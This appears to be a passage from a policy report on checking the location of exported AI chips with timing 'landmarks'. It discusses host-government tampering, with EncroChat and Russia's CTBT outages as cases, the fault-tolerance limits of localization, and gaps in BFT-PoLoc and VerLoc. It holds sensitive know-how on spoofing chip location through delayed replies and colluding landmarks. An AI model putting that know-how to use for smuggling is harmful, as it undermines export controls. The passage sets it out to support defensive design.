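Host governments have four kinds of power over a landmark. The most dangerous are the ones that can produce falsely short readings, because these can let a smuggled chip pass verification. Silencing a landmark does less harm, provided the regulator never passes a chip without proof of its location.

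| Power | Can it pass a smuggled chip? | Can it silence the landmark? | Could it stay secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal orders to the operator or data centre | Yes, if officials gain control of the timing program or signing key | Yes | Yes |
| Physical access or seizure | Yes, if officials open or move the server without the operator noticing | Yes | Covert access could, but open seizure could not |
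| Control of the surrounding network | No, if the landmark's keys are properly registered | Yes | Added delay could pass for congestion |
| Refusing or ending the landmark's operation | No | Yes | Only the reason could |

### How French police took over EncroChat's server

EncroChat sold encrypted phones, many of them to criminals. French gendarmes began investigating the phones in 2017 and found that the company ran its service from servers in France, according to the *Joint Eurojust-Europol press release* (2020). Computer Weekly's *European Court of Justice ruling on EncroChat* reports that investigators copied data from the servers at the OVH data centre in Roubaix in 2018 and 2019.

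In the spring of 2020, with authorisation from a court in Lille, a French and Dutch team loaded spying software onto EncroChat's Roubaix server. The server then sent the software, disguised as an update, to customers' phones. The operation affected users in 122 countries, according to *Opinion of Advocate General Ćapeta* (Ćapeta, 2023), a legal opinion for the EU's Court of Justice. EncroChat realised only on 13 June that a public authority had got into its system.

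The facts of the EncroChat case are well established and apply readily to landmarks. A government with the same access to a landmark server could install a timing program that reports false times for selected chips. Copying the server's disk, as investigators did with EncroChat's, would expose any signing key stored there, though not one held in a hardware security module. The operator might not notice quickly, since EncroChat took weeks to detect the intrusion even though its business was secrecy.

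The EncroChat case shows that a government can do this, but the French police were pursuing drug traffickers under a judge's supervision, so it doesn't show that a government would do the same for smugglers. It can also be hard to find out afterwards what officials did. A Berlin court asked whether prosecutors could request EncroChat data when "blanket secrecy" prevented anyone from verifying its integrity. A regulator that suspected a landmark had been tampered with might likewise be refused the information needed to check.

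The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *EncroChat* (2024) that a member state must notify another member state when it infiltrates devices on that state's territory, and that the notified state can object. The ruling does not give the United States a right to be warned before a host government alters a landmark on its own territory.

Police with a warrant can also enter the data centre and get into a caged rack. Seizing the server openly would achieve little, because the operator would cancel its key and ignore its readings. Covert access is more useful, and a state laboratory could easily afford the physical attacks on enclaves that university researchers have demonstrated. Inspecting the landmark after every unexplained outage is a weaker defence against a government than against a bribed technician, since a government could arrange a power cut for the whole building to explain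 the outage.

Officials could move a sealed server to China and redirect its internet traffic there. Its clock would still be accurate and its key untouched, but it would record short round-trip times for smuggled chips nearby. The operator could detect the move by requiring the landmark to keep replying quickly to a trusted server near its original site.

### What control of the network adds

Jabber.ru is a Russian messaging service that kept its servers with two hosting companies in Germany, Hetzner and Linode. In October 2023 its operators reported that someone had been intercepting encrypted connections to the servers at both companies. The interceptor had obtained new certificates for the service from Let's Encrypt, which issues them automatically, and used them to pose as jabber.ru to its users. *Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode targeting the largest Russian XMPP*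 (ValdikSS, 2023) reports no sign of a break-in on the servers. The operators noticed the interception only because one of the false certificates expired without being replaced.

The German state is suspected of the interception, but this has not been confirmed. ValdikSS wrote, "We believe this is lawful interception Hetzner and Linode were forced to setup." The Record asked the companies and the German government about the incident, but none of them had explained it by the time of publication. *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident* also considers the German state the likely culprit, but says both companies might have agreed voluntarily to a wiretapping request. Jabber.ru had moved to Germany to avoid Russian surveillance, so choosing a country for its rule of law did not prevent interception.

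A government that intercepted every message between a landmark and a chip still could not make a distant chip look near, because it could not forge the chip's signature and would see each random challenge only after the landmark had started timing. It could slow the chip's replies, which would cause false alarms, or block them. It could also delay the messages that landmarks use to check one another's positions.

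The weak point is how a landmark proves its identity. The certificates in the jabber.ru case depended on a test of whether the applicant controlled the service's domain name, and anyone who controls the traffic to a server can pass that test. In designs where the chip does the timing, a certificate obtained this way would let a machine beside a smuggled chip in Shenzhen pose as the landmark in Kuala Lumpur. Storing the landmarks' public keys in the chip's firmware or in the regulator's own register, instead of relying on ordinary web certificates, would fix this.

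### The landmarks that matter most

China's government has the strongest motive to falsify readings, but an export check doesn't need landmarks in China. A chip passes if the circle around at least one landmark contains no forbidden territory. A circle centred on Shanghai always contains some, so a landmark there could not make a smuggled chip pass under this rule, even if Chinese officials fully controlled it. Its readings could still distort the result if the software used the overlap of all the circles or used those readings in calibration, which is a good reason to leave the landmark out.

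IAPS warns against placing landmarks within an adversary's "striking distance". It gives the example of the Chinese military, whose agents could reach landmarks in China in person as well as over the internet. IAPS acknowledges that, security aside, landmarks there would be desirable because they would locate chips more precisely and with more confidence. It leaves open whether sufficiently secure servers could one day make such sites acceptable.

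Without landmarks in China, location estimates are less precise. A fast reply to a landmark in Shanghai would prove that a chip was in or near the city, although a careful smuggler would delay the reply. Landmarks in China would also improve calibration by showing how quickly traffic travels between Chinese cities and Osaka. When all the landmarks are on one side of a chip, its estimated position tends to be less certain, and IAPS expects that a smuggler with fast private fibre could shift the estimate towards the landmarks. These losses would hamper a search for a stolen chip, but they matter much less when checking only whether one circle excludes China.

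The critical landmarks are in permitted countries close to China or Russia, or on smuggling routes. In the earlier Malaysian example, a landmark in Kuala Lumpur could accept any reply that took less than about 19 ms. If officials there made it report 10 ms for chips in Shenzhen, those chips would pass. With landmarks as sparse as IAPS proposes for parts of Southeast Asia, one government could decide the result for many chips.

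A host government could interfere with a landmark, or fail to protect it, without being hostile to the United States. It might see US export controls as another country's law and give the landmark no protection. China might use trade to pressure it, or it might want the investment and taxes from a busy data-centre industry, whoever uses the chips. There is no public evidence that any government on a diversion route has interfered with a location check, but the checks are so new that there has been little opportunity.

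These governments also have a reason not to falsify readings. The United States could restrict exports of advanced chips to any country it caught doing so, and the harm to that country would probably outweigh what it gained from protecting a few smugglers.

Where the timing margin is wide, the regulator can avoid relying on a host government it doubts by using a landmark in a neighbouring country. Singapore is about 300 km from Kuala Lumpur and just under 2,000 km from Hainan. A chip in Kuala Lumpur could answer a Singapore landmark in as little as 3 ms, and any reply under about 19 ms would exclude Hainan. The Malaysian government would still control part of the network between the chip and the landmark, but could only use this to slow the replies. The regulator would then depend on Singapore, which is also a trading hub for AI chips, so using landmarks under both governments would be safer.

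This does not work for Gdansk. A landmark in Berlin would have to distinguish a chip in Gdansk from one in Kaliningrad, about 100 km further away, and ordinary network detours would hide the 1 ms difference.

### Russia's silent monitoring stations

IAPS asks whether attempts to track nuclear materials offer lessons for chip tracking. The monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty may be a closer match, because it relies on equipment inside the countries it monitors. The network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries when complete, according to *The International Monitoring System* by the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna. Local institutions operate the stations under contract with the CTBTO.

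On 8 August 2019, an explosion during a rocket engine test in northern Russia killed five employees of the state nuclear company Rosatom. US experts suspected that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Two days later, the two nearest stations that detect radioactive particles, Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data. Any particles from the blast were likely to reach them at about that time, according to a simulation described in *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (The Moscow Times, 2019). Three more stations, Bilibino, Zalesovo and Peleduy, also went offline.

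Russian officials told the CTBTO that there were "communication and network issues". The Fiji Times reported that it was not clear what had caused the outage or whether Russia had tampered with the stations. The circumstances are suspicious because Russia's Defence Ministry both operated the stations and conducted the missile test, as Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) points out. Michael Schöppner, a scientist who works closely with the CTBTO, said in DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* that someone might have switched off the stations in the path of the air from the accident.

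*The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (Pollack, 2019) describes a calculation by Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, who found it extraordinarily unlikely that five stations would independently stop sending data within days of each other. This result is strong evidence against five separate faults. It does not rule out a fault in something the stations shared, such as a communications system, though a shared fault so soon after a nuclear accident would be quite a coincidence. Pollack suggests that Russia may have wanted to avoid embarrassment at home or to stop foreigners from working out the engine's design.

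By 20 August, Peleduy and Bilibino were transmitting again and sending their missing data. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary and that the accident was not a matter for the CTBTO.

The sensor outage probably could not have hidden a nuclear test. Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute said in Dawn's *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019) that the network was too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding data. Coxhead and Jepsen (2009), in *Putting the CTBT into practice*, likewise expect several stations, usually in different countries, to detect most events of interest. Landmarks have less of this backup, because distant stations can detect a nuclear explosion but only a nearby landmark can prove that a chip in Gdansk is not in Kaliningrad.

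### What signing cannot prevent

The test ban network's designers expected some hosts to be dishonest, and Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes their precautions. Each station creates its signing key inside a security token and signs the data it sends. The data centre in Vienna checks the signatures and excludes data that fails the check from event detection. National data centres can also check the signatures. The equipment sits in a locked vault, cabinet or building with a switch that reports intrusions, and the station must authenticate every remote command, so an impostor cannot change its settings.

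A landmark network could copy all of this at little cost for a few dozen servers. But a valid signature shows only that nobody has altered the data since the station signed it. A host can still withhold the data, as the events of 2019 showed.

A signature also does not prove that the instrument measured the right thing. If a host fed filtered air to a radiation sensor, the station would sign an accurate measurement of clean air. A landmark with a slowed clock or a leaked challenge would also sign misleading readings with its genuine key. The CTBTO therefore also looks for sudden changes in each station's background readings and compares signals between stations. A verifier could similarly check landmarks by repeatedly timing them against one another.

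Stored data can make up for some interruptions. In *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, Draelos advised that stations keep their data for a short time, and the Russian stations that came back online in 2019 were able to fill in gaps. A landmark can fill gaps this way only if it has lost contact with the regulator but can still reach the chips. If the host cuts it off from the internet altogether, it can't take any readings to send later.

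### Making silence count as a failure

The cheapest remedy is to treat any chip without a recent proof of location as having failed its check, even if its landmark is to blame. IAPS already lists a chip's failure to report as grounds for suspicion. Under this rule, if Malaysia shut down its only landmark, every AI chip in the country that depended on it would soon come under investigation. The shutdown would hurt Malaysia's own data centres, and smugglers would gain nothing.

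Honest customers would suffer too whenever a cable broke, so the regulator would need to allow some time for repairs, but not much. In the Super Micro case, servers worth more than half a billion dollars allegedly went to China within a few weeks. A grace period of a few days, with a second landmark to take over, seems more sensible than one of a few months.

A failed check should also have mild consequences at first. If chips stopped working whenever nobody could verify their location, a host government could disable chips in neighbouring countries by switching off a landmark. If a failed check led to an investigation instead, the regulator would have time to see that hundreds of customers lost the same landmark on the same day, and to ask the host government about it first.

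### Embassies and host agreements

An embassy would be a good place for a landmark in a country whose government the regulator distrusts. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, local officials may not enter without the mission's consent, so the host cannot legally search or seize the server. The staff who maintain it can answer to the government that sent them. The host still controls the network outside, but if the keys are properly registered, it can only add delay or cut the connection. Neither would let a smuggled chip pass the location check.

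The disadvantages are mostly practical. An embassy's internet connection is likely to be slower than a data centre's, but this doesn't matter much in Kuala Lumpur because the margin is wide. A chip in Johor, where many of Malaysia's data centres are, is about 300 km away, so it needs at least 3 ms to answer and can take up to about 19 ms. An embassy landmark would be far less useful where the margin is 1 ms.

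The host might also object that the embassy was running a surveillance system, and some countries would not want to be seen allowing it. Other legally protected premises, such as the local office of an international organisation, might cause less offence. Even if outsiders can't enter the embassy, its own staff could still take bribes.

For landmarks in ordinary data centres, the regulator could negotiate an agreement with the host government. The CTBTO's contracts with station operators are a partial precedent, although they mainly cover maintenance and the quality and availability of data. Russia's conduct in 2019 suggests that a landmark agreement should also make sending the readings obligatory, so that no minister can later call it voluntary, and give inspectors access soon after any outage. The Russian stations belonged to the same ministry as the missile, so the agreement should also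 bar any agency with an interest in the result from controlling the landmark.

An agreement with the host government cannot prevent a secret court order, but it can make interference with landmarks a breach with a known penalty. The United States decides which countries' buyers get licences for advanced chips, so BIS could offer easier licensing to countries that sign one and withdraw it from any that break the agreement.

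### Landmarks that rivals run together

Landmarks inside China would be needed if the United States and China agreed to limit their own AI computing and wanted to verify each other's compliance. Chinese data centres would then have to show that their chips were at the locations China had declared. Replies to a landmark in Osaka could not show that, because the chips would be too far away.

China has so far treated chip tracking as a threat. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chips, and cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had "backdoors". IAPS says that location checks would not allow invasive monitoring and would only let owners make verifiable claims about their chips. But it also suggests that regulators could use the results to disable chips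 or slow them remotely. A Chinese official could reasonably see a landmark run by Washington as the first part of such a system and refuse to host it, or insist on controlling it.

*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, a 1988 paper from Sandia National Laboratories, describes a way for two governments to share equipment that neither would trust the other to run. The method combines two or more separate authentication systems, so each side has to trust only the part it supplied. Everyone can read all the data, and nobody can forge it undetected unless every party takes part.

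A shared landmark could contain one timing device from each country. Each device would send the chip its own random number and time the reply with its own clock, and the chip would sign both numbers. The US would rely on the American device, and China could use its own device to confirm that the Americans were not inventing violations. But the 1988 scheme assumes that the only way to cheat is to manipulate data. On Chinese territory, Chinese officials might open the American device, so it would still need a tamper-resistant case and regular inspections.

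Treaty arrangements of this kind can work between rivals, but slowly. Russia now hosts 32 test ban stations, and the last, a joint project of the CTBTO and a Russian Defence Ministry service, took 13 years to complete, according to CTBTO's *Russia's last global monitoring system station installed, sending data*. The CTBTO collects data but does not judge whether anyone has broken the treaty. Governments can obtain the raw data and reach their own conclusions, so a state does not have to accept its rival's interpretation.

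Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments would need about five years of serious effort before they could verify an agreement regulating data-centre computation. Their proposals include special verification hardware and a data centre that all sides have checked. That data centre would be a good place for a shared landmark. Either government could still cut the landmark off, so the agreement would have to state how long a landmark could go without responding before the other side was entitled to treat the chips around it as unaccounted for.

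## How many bad landmarks can the calculation tolerate?

Inspections, guarded hardware and host agreements should keep most landmarks trustworthy, but a network of several dozen may still contain a few bad ones. Software can combine the readings so that the answer is still correct, in theory as long as fewer than half the landmarks are bad. Sheng and colleagues, whose method is the most relevant to AI chips, claim to tolerate only 2% bad landmarks in practice, because discarding suspicious readings also discards good ones.

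### Combining ranges when one is false

The simplest version of the problem has one dimension. Suppose four instruments estimate how far a train has travelled along a line, and at most one of them is wrong. The train is at 125 km. The three good instruments give ranges of 100–140 km, 110–150 km and 120–160 km, and the bad one gives 135–175 km.

All four ranges overlap between 135 and 140 km, so a program that chose the stretch with the most agreement would exclude the train's true position. It is safer to keep every point that at least three ranges include, because the three good ranges must all include the true position. That gives 120–150 km. The good ranges alone would have given 120–140 km, so the false range made the answer less precise but not wrong.

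Keith Marzullo developed this approach in the 1980s for choosing among unreliable clocks, and computers still use a refined version to set the time over the internet. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) applied it to sensors used by process-control programs. If at most *f* of *n* ranges are wrong, the answer runs from the lowest to the highest point that at least *n* − *f* ranges include.

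With too few instruments, the answer can become imprecise. Suppose two good instruments give 100–140 km and 130–170 km, and a bad one gives 0–1,000 km. Every point from 100 to 170 km is in at least two of the three ranges, so the answer is wider than either good range.

This cannot happen if fewer than a third of the instruments are bad. Each end of the answer is in at least *n* − *f* ranges, so at least *n* − 2*f* ranges include both ends. If *n* is more than 3*f*, one of those ranges must be good, and the answer cannot be wider than that range. *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) found a similar limit in simulations of ten sensors, where Marzullo's method performed well until more than a third were faulty.

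Sheng and colleagues use the same idea on a map. Their quorum rule for landmarks keeps every place that enough circles cover.

### Why the honest landmarks must outnumber the bad ones by three

Zhong, Jadliwala and colleagues (2008), in *Towards a Theory of Robust Localization Against Malicious Beacon Nodes*, worked out the limit for two dimensions. They considered a wireless device that finds its position from its distances to fixed radio beacons, some of which lie in concert. With *n* beacons, of which *k* are malicious, they proved that:

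- no method can guarantee a limit on the error if *k* ≥ (*n* − 2)/2
- some methods can guarantee one if *k* ≤ (*n* − 3)/2.

Because *n* and *k* are whole numbers, no case falls between the two conditions. The honest beacons must outnumber the malicious ones by at least three. The calculation needs five beacons to tolerate one malicious beacon. With ten it can tolerate three, and with 40 it can tolerate 18.

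The proof uses mirror images. Suppose a line runs through two honest beacons, and the device is either at a point north of the line or at that point's mirror image to the south. Each honest beacon is equally far from both points, so its distance report fits either one. The remaining beacons are split into two equal groups. If the device is at the northern point, the first group reports true distances and the second reports distances to the southern point. If the device is at the southern point, the second group reports true distances and the first reports distances to the northern point. The full set of reports is the same in both cases, so no calculation can determine which group's reports are false, and the two points can be as far apart as the adversary likes.

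If *k* beacons are malicious and *k* + 3 are honest, the adversary can't make a false location fit as many reports as the true one. Any location that fits the reports of at least *k* + 3 beacons must fit at least three honest ones, and accurate distances from three beacons that are not in a straight line determine a position.

A guaranteed limit on the error can still be a large one. Zhong and colleagues' formula is equivalent to:

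error < 2*ε* / sin(½ arcsin(*γ* sin(*α*/2)))

Here *ε* is the largest error in an honest distance. The ratio *γ* is the shortest distance between two beacons divided by the longest distance from the device to a beacon, and *α* is the smallest angle between any two lines joining pairs of beacons. If *γ* is 0.5 and *α* is 5 degrees, values that five beacons can achieve, the limit is about 183 times *ε*. An error of 10 km in the honest distances could then put the calculated position more than 1,800 km from the true one. This is a worst case, and Zhong and colleagues report very good accuracy in simulations.

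The methods also need an upper limit on how many beacons could be cheating. *Secure Distance-based Localization in the Presence of Cheating Beacon Nodes* (Jadliwala, Zhong and colleagues, 2009) proves the same thresholds but assumes that this limit is correct. A regulator would have to guess it. If the guess is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, the regulator discards good readings.

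An export check is easier in one respect, because it only has to show that a chip is outside forbidden territory. To stop *k* bad landmarks from getting a smuggled chip approved, the regulator must require *k* + 1 circles that exclude that territory. For a chip outside the territory to pass even when all *k* bad landmarks obstruct it, *k* + 1 honest landmarks must be able to provide such circles. The regulator therefore needs 2*k* + 1 landmarks in total, which means three to tolerate one bad landmark and five to tolerate two.

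Only landmarks close enough to the chip to exclude the forbidden territory count when working out how many bad ones the calculation can tolerate. If a network has 40 landmarks but only three can show that a Tokyo chip is outside China, the calculation can tolerate one bad landmark when checking that chip, not 18.

### What changes when the chip holder delays replies

Zhong and colleagues assume that honest beacons measure distance accurately. Honest landmarks can't guarantee accurate measurements for AI chips, because the chip holder can delay replies. Some methods that cope well with dishonest landmarks stop working when the honest ones are also inaccurate.

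One method is least median of squares, which Zhong and colleagues mention as earlier work by Li and others. For each possible location, the software calculates the difference between each reported distance and the distance expected from that location. Ordinary least squares chooses the location with the smallest sum of squared differences, so a few grossly false distances can dominate the result. The median method chooses the location where the middle squared difference is smallest.

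Suppose two of five landmarks collude to make a chip appear 1,000 km from its true position. At the true position, the differences might be 10, 20 and 30 km for the honest landmarks and 900 and 950 km for the bad ones. At the false position, they might be 600, 700 and 800 km for the honest landmarks and zero for the bad ones. Least squares favors the false position, because its squared differences add up to about 1.5 million, compared with about 1.7 million for the true position. The median method favors the true position, because its middle difference is 30 km, compared with 600 km for the false position. *RSSI-based Secure Localization in the Presence of Malicious Nodes in Sensor Networks* (2019) reviews several robust methods, including one that assumes fewer than half the reference points are malicious.

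If the chip holder is helping the bad landmarks, it can delay its replies so that some of the honest readings also fit the false position. If enough of them do, the middle difference will point to that position too.

Small lies are a problem even when the chip holder doesn't help the liars. *Voting Scheme to Strengthen Localization Security in Randomly Deployed Wireless Sensor Networks* (2025) simulated two reference points lying together. One test had only seven reference points, and two is the most liars that Zhong and colleagues' theorem allows among seven. All the methods compared became worse at detecting the attackers as random noise increased, because small lies were hard to tell from noise. Internet delays are also noisy, and in Gdansk a smuggler needs only a small lie.

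### How BFT-PoLoc sets a limit in each direction

Sheng and colleagues' method, BFT-PoLoc, avoids the problem of delayed replies by treating every reading only as a maximum distance. "BFT" stands for "Byzantine fortified trigonometry". In computing, a participant with a Byzantine fault may behave in any way, including lying in concert with others.

The system starts from the location that the machine claims and selects every landmark within 2,000 km of it. Each landmark converts its lowest round-trip time to a maximum distance using its calibration curve. The software then works out how far from the claimed location the machine could be, in each direction, without leaving that landmark's circle:

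limit = √(*D*² − *c*² sin² *a*) − *c* cos *a*

*D* is the maximum distance from the landmark, *c* is the landmark's distance from the claimed location, and *a* is the angle between the chosen direction and the direction directly away from the landmark.

Suppose a chip is registered in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark about 300 km away in Singapore gets a reply that places the chip within 400 km of the landmark. Directly away from Singapore, where *a* is zero, the chip can be at most 100 km from Kuala Lumpur. In the opposite direction, through Singapore and beyond, it can be up to 700 km from Kuala Lumpur.

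Each landmark gives its own limit in each direction. For each direction, the software drops the smallest share *β* of these limits and keeps the next smallest. With ten landmarks and *β* set at 0.3, it drops the three smallest and keeps the fourth. It drops the small limits because a landmark that is helping a smuggler has to make the chip look close. The software then takes the largest limit it kept in any direction, which Sheng and colleagues call the "uncertainty". If this is 800 km, the chip should be no more than 800 km from where it claims to be.

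They prove in their soundness theorem that a machine is never further from its claimed location than the uncertainty, even if it lies about where it is. If it were further away in some direction, the limit the software kept in that direction would be too small, and so would all the limits it dropped there. An honest landmark can't give a limit that is too small, because the machine can only slow its replies. All those limits would therefore have to come from bad landmarks, and there would be more bad landmarks than the rule allows.

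Sheng and colleagues' formula tolerates slightly fewer bad landmarks than they describe. In the example with ten landmarks, the formula keeps the third-smallest limit, which is safe only if at most two landmarks are bad. An engineer who implements the method should drop the three smallest limits and keep the fourth-smallest.

A second theorem shows that no smaller uncertainty would be safe with the same readings. The machine would be at the edge of the region if the bad landmarks all reported a distance of zero and the honest landmark whose limit the software kept measured the distance exactly.

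### How missing replies can undo the guarantee

The chip holder can exploit how the system handles very slow replies. The system leaves out a landmark if a reply to it takes longer than any it recorded during calibration. Suppose two of ten landmarks are bad and *β* is 0.2, so the software should drop two limits. If the holder delays replies to five honest landmarks until the system excludes them, five landmarks remain, including both bad ones. The software then drops only one limit (20% of five), and the second false limit decides the result.

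Missing replies cause a similar problem because the published algorithm assigns a distance of zero to a landmark without a reading. If the chip ignores two honest landmarks, the algorithm can use both exclusions on their zeros and leave both false limits in place.

A simple fix for both gaps is to treat a missing or very slow reply as a circle that covers the whole Earth. The landmark still counts towards the total, but its reading no longer helps to show that the chip is near its claimed location.

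### Protecting the calibration

The soundness theorem also depends on calibration, because it assumes that the software never underestimates an honest landmark's distance from the chip. Sheng and colleagues make such underestimates unlikely by drawing the curve through the greatest distances in the data. They first used only servers within 2,000 km of each landmark, then realised that more distant servers might reply just as fast over a good route. They now add every server that replies within the same time, including some 3,500 km away.

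Landmarks can collect the data by timing either trusted servers at known positions or one another. The second method lets a bad landmark enlarge the others' circles.

Sheng and colleagues divide every distance by its delay and discard the share *β* with the highest ratios. A more obvious defence is to group the measurements into narrow bands of delay and discard the greatest distances in each band. Bad landmarks could defeat this by concentrating their false points in a few bands, because one exaggerated distance also raises the curve at longer delays.

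In a simulation with 400 landmarks, 20% of which doubled their reported distances, this filter kept the curve close to the one that honest landmarks would produce. But when every landmark was honest, the filter discarded good measurements from the fastest routes. This made the curve too low, which could let a smuggled chip pass. Bad landmarks that understated their distances could have the same effect, because the filter would keep their points and discard honest ones.

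Sheng and colleagues suggest multiplying the filtered distances by a correction factor and show the effect of a factor of 1.2. This restores some safety but enlarges the circles. A circle with a radius of 850 km around Osaka would grow to 1,020 km and include a corner of China.

Another simulation tested a method that estimates missing delays from the measured ones and identifies corrupted landmarks. Of the 100 landmarks, 10 to 40 were bad. The method worked better with more measurements and fewer bad landmarks.

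The paper's figure of over 95% accuracy with an honest majority comes from simulated calibration. It measures how well the software recovers a straight-line relationship between delay and distance, not how often the system locates a machine correctly. The working system used the version of calibration that trusts the servers, so the filter has not been tested in the real world.

### What the tests measured

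Sheng and colleagues tested the system on 450 RIPE Atlas nodes in the United States. They first used 22 and then 37 of their own landmarks, which they ran on public clouds in the United States, Canada and Mexico. For a larger test, they used 450 Atlas nodes as landmarks.

| Landmarks | Honest targets with uncertainty under 100 km | Honest targets with uncertainty under 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | About 20% | About 80% |
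| 37 | About 25% | About 85% |
| 450 | About 45% | About 95% |

The implementation plan *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites this work as evidence of accuracy within a 100 km radius in the United States with 450 landmarks, but fewer than half the targets were located that accurately.

The team also had 206 nodes in Mexico, Canada, Puerto Rico and Cuba falsely claim to be in the United States. Every one had an uncertainty of more than 1,000 km, so a 1,000 km limit caught them all. With 450 landmarks, the same limit wrongly rejected 5% of honest targets. A 1,500 km limit wrongly rejected 2% but caught only 90% of the false claims. In a smaller test, targets in Europe and South America connected through VPN servers in the United States, which only increased their uncertainty.

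A limit of 1,000 km would be enough in Kuala Lumpur, which is about 1,900 km from Hainan. It would barely work in Tokyo, which is about 1,080 km from the nearest part of China, and would not work in Gdansk.

All those results assume honest landmarks. Sheng and colleagues also considered cases in which 2%, 5% and 10% of the landmarks in the 450-landmark network were bad. In each case they discarded the same share of readings and measured the loss of accuracy. The 12% error rate with 2% bad landmarks comes from this test, compared with 5% of honest targets rejected when every landmark was honest. Accuracy fell further as the share of bad landmarks increased.

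This is a useful measure of the downside of protection, but it does not show that the system resists an attack. The team describes no test in which a machine abroad claimed to be in the United States while bad landmarks supported the claim with short times. The evidence that such a claim would fail is the soundness theorem, which is strong evidence only if its assumptions hold.

The description of the test also says that the team discarded the highest values, while the algorithm discards the lowest. This is probably a slip, because the software keeps one of the smallest limits in each direction, so removing the largest ones would hardly have changed the result.

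In theory, a guarantee is possible even when almost half the landmarks are bad. The 2% figure is much lower because it reflects how many honest machines the designers were willing to reject. Two per cent of 450 landmarks is nine. In some directions only a few landmarks give tight limits, so dropping nine can leave the software with a much looser one.

A network for AI chips would face this problem sooner. One bad landmark in a network of 40 is already 2.5% of the landmarks, and Sheng and colleagues' network of 37 rejected 15% of honest targets even with every landmark's limits in use. They do not report how many it would have rejected with even one landmark's limits discarded.

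They recovered two to six percentage points of accuracy by ignoring a 60-degree sector around the direction with the greatest uncertainty, and suggest that this might make 10% bad landmarks tolerable. Ignoring a sector would be dangerous in an export check, since the sector might point towards China.

A better shortcut would be to check only the directions that lead to forbidden territory. An export check doesn't need to rule out that a Tokyo chip is far out in the Pacific, and a check that ignored that possibility would probably reject fewer honest chips than BFT-PoLoc did in these tests.

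### Bad landmarks that are close together

Sheng and colleagues assume that the adversary corrupts landmarks uniformly at random across the map. The soundness theorem holds without this assumption, as long as the share of bad landmarks among those selected for a particular check is small enough. But without random placement, a small share across the whole network is weak evidence of a small share near any one chip.

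Suppose a network has 40 landmarks, and five of them can show that chips in a certain country are outside China. A rule that tolerates two bad landmarks requires three of the five to confirm a chip's location. If four of the 40 became bad at random, the chance that three or more of them were among those five would be about 0.4%. But if the four are in the same country and its government controls them all, they could easily be among the five. The government could then get any chip confirmed as outside China, even though 90% of the network would still be honest.

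The problem is worse because a landmark's usefulness depends on its direction from the chip. As the Singapore example shows, a landmark gives its tightest limit in the direction straight away from it. For a chip in Gdansk, the direction that matters is east, towards Kaliningrad, so the most useful landmarks are in Gdansk itself or to the west. These might all be in Poland and Germany, and one of those governments could control most of the useful readings while controlling very little of the network.

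Calibration also depends on the bad landmarks being randomly placed. Removing scattered ones leaves a smaller but still representative set of measurements, but if they are all in one region, removing them leaves the calibration curve with no data about that region's routes, which may be slower or faster than the rest.

A regulator should therefore count bad landmarks separately for each place it wants to check, and assume that all the landmarks one government or company controls could go bad together. On that assumption, even a network of several hundred landmarks might not tolerate all those in one country going bad.

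### VerLoc's randomly chosen references

VerLoc, a system by Kohls and Diaz in which servers check one another, deals with dishonest participants by assigning the checkers at random. Every server first commits to its public key. The network then publishes an unpredictable random number, such as one derived from the next Bitcoin block. A function combines this number with each server's key to produce that server's list of 50 reference servers. Anyone can repeat the calculation, so a server can't choose colluding servers as its references.

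If server A has B on its list, B must add A to its own, so that each checks the other. In a network of 1,000 servers, this rule gives at least 98% of them 80 or more references. Kohls and Diaz found that accuracy improved a lot between 10 and 80 references but only a little beyond that.

Kohls and Diaz simulated 1,000 servers in 15 European countries. With no attack, the median error was 103 km and the system identified the right country 92% of the time. They then increased the share of malicious servers, all of which reported the wrong country and coordinated their timings.

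| Malicious servers | False locations accepted | Honest servers rejected | Honest servers confirmed in the right country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 815 of 950 (86%) |
| 10% | 0 | 2 | 756 of 900 (84%) |
| 20% | 0 | 23 | 627 of 800 (78%) |
| 25% | 0 | 58 | 555 of 750 (74%) |
| 30% | 3 | 105 | 476 of 700 (68%) |
| 35% | 3 | 151 | 401 of 650 (62%) |

Only three of 350 false claims succeeded against VerLoc, even when 35% of the servers were malicious. VerLoc fails mainly by rejecting honest servers or placing them in the wrong country. Its limit of about 20% malicious servers isn't comparable with the limit Sheng and colleagues claim for BFT-PoLoc, which is a tenth as high. VerLoc's limit comes from simulated attacks in a dense European network and concerns the most likely country, while BFT-PoLoc's comes from discarding real readings and concerns a guaranteed maximum distance.

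The trial on real servers gives some idea of how noise would affect VerLoc. The median error was 60 km, but some estimates were far off, which raised the average for the 943 European servers in the analysis to 178 km. When Kohls and Diaz applied the confidence score, a third of the servers fell below the passing mark, even with more allowance for slow connections than in the simulations. They did not expect anyone to be manipulating the timings, although some servers may have reported the wrong location.

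The AI chip network that IAPS proposes could not use this method as it stands. The method uses 80 landmarks for each check, but the network would have only several dozen in total, and many would be too far from a given chip to distinguish one country from its neighbour. Kohls and Diaz acknowledge that random selection prevents them from favouring nearby landmarks, which would be more accurate. If only three landmarks are close enough to Tokyo, the regulator has to use all three and cannot choose at random.

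VerLoc also shares BFT-PoLoc's weakness against bad landmarks in well-chosen places, because its simulated attackers controlled randomly chosen servers. Kohls and Diaz explain that an adversary would do better near the border of the country it falsely claims, or where one of its servers is the only reference in a certain direction. Direction matters a lot in Spain, which is at the edge of the European network. References were mostly on one side in 95% of the failed checks there, compared with 20% in Romania. Kohls and Diaz leave deliberate placement to future work, including attempts to make servers appear to be in a particular country.

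### Later research has not tested either system

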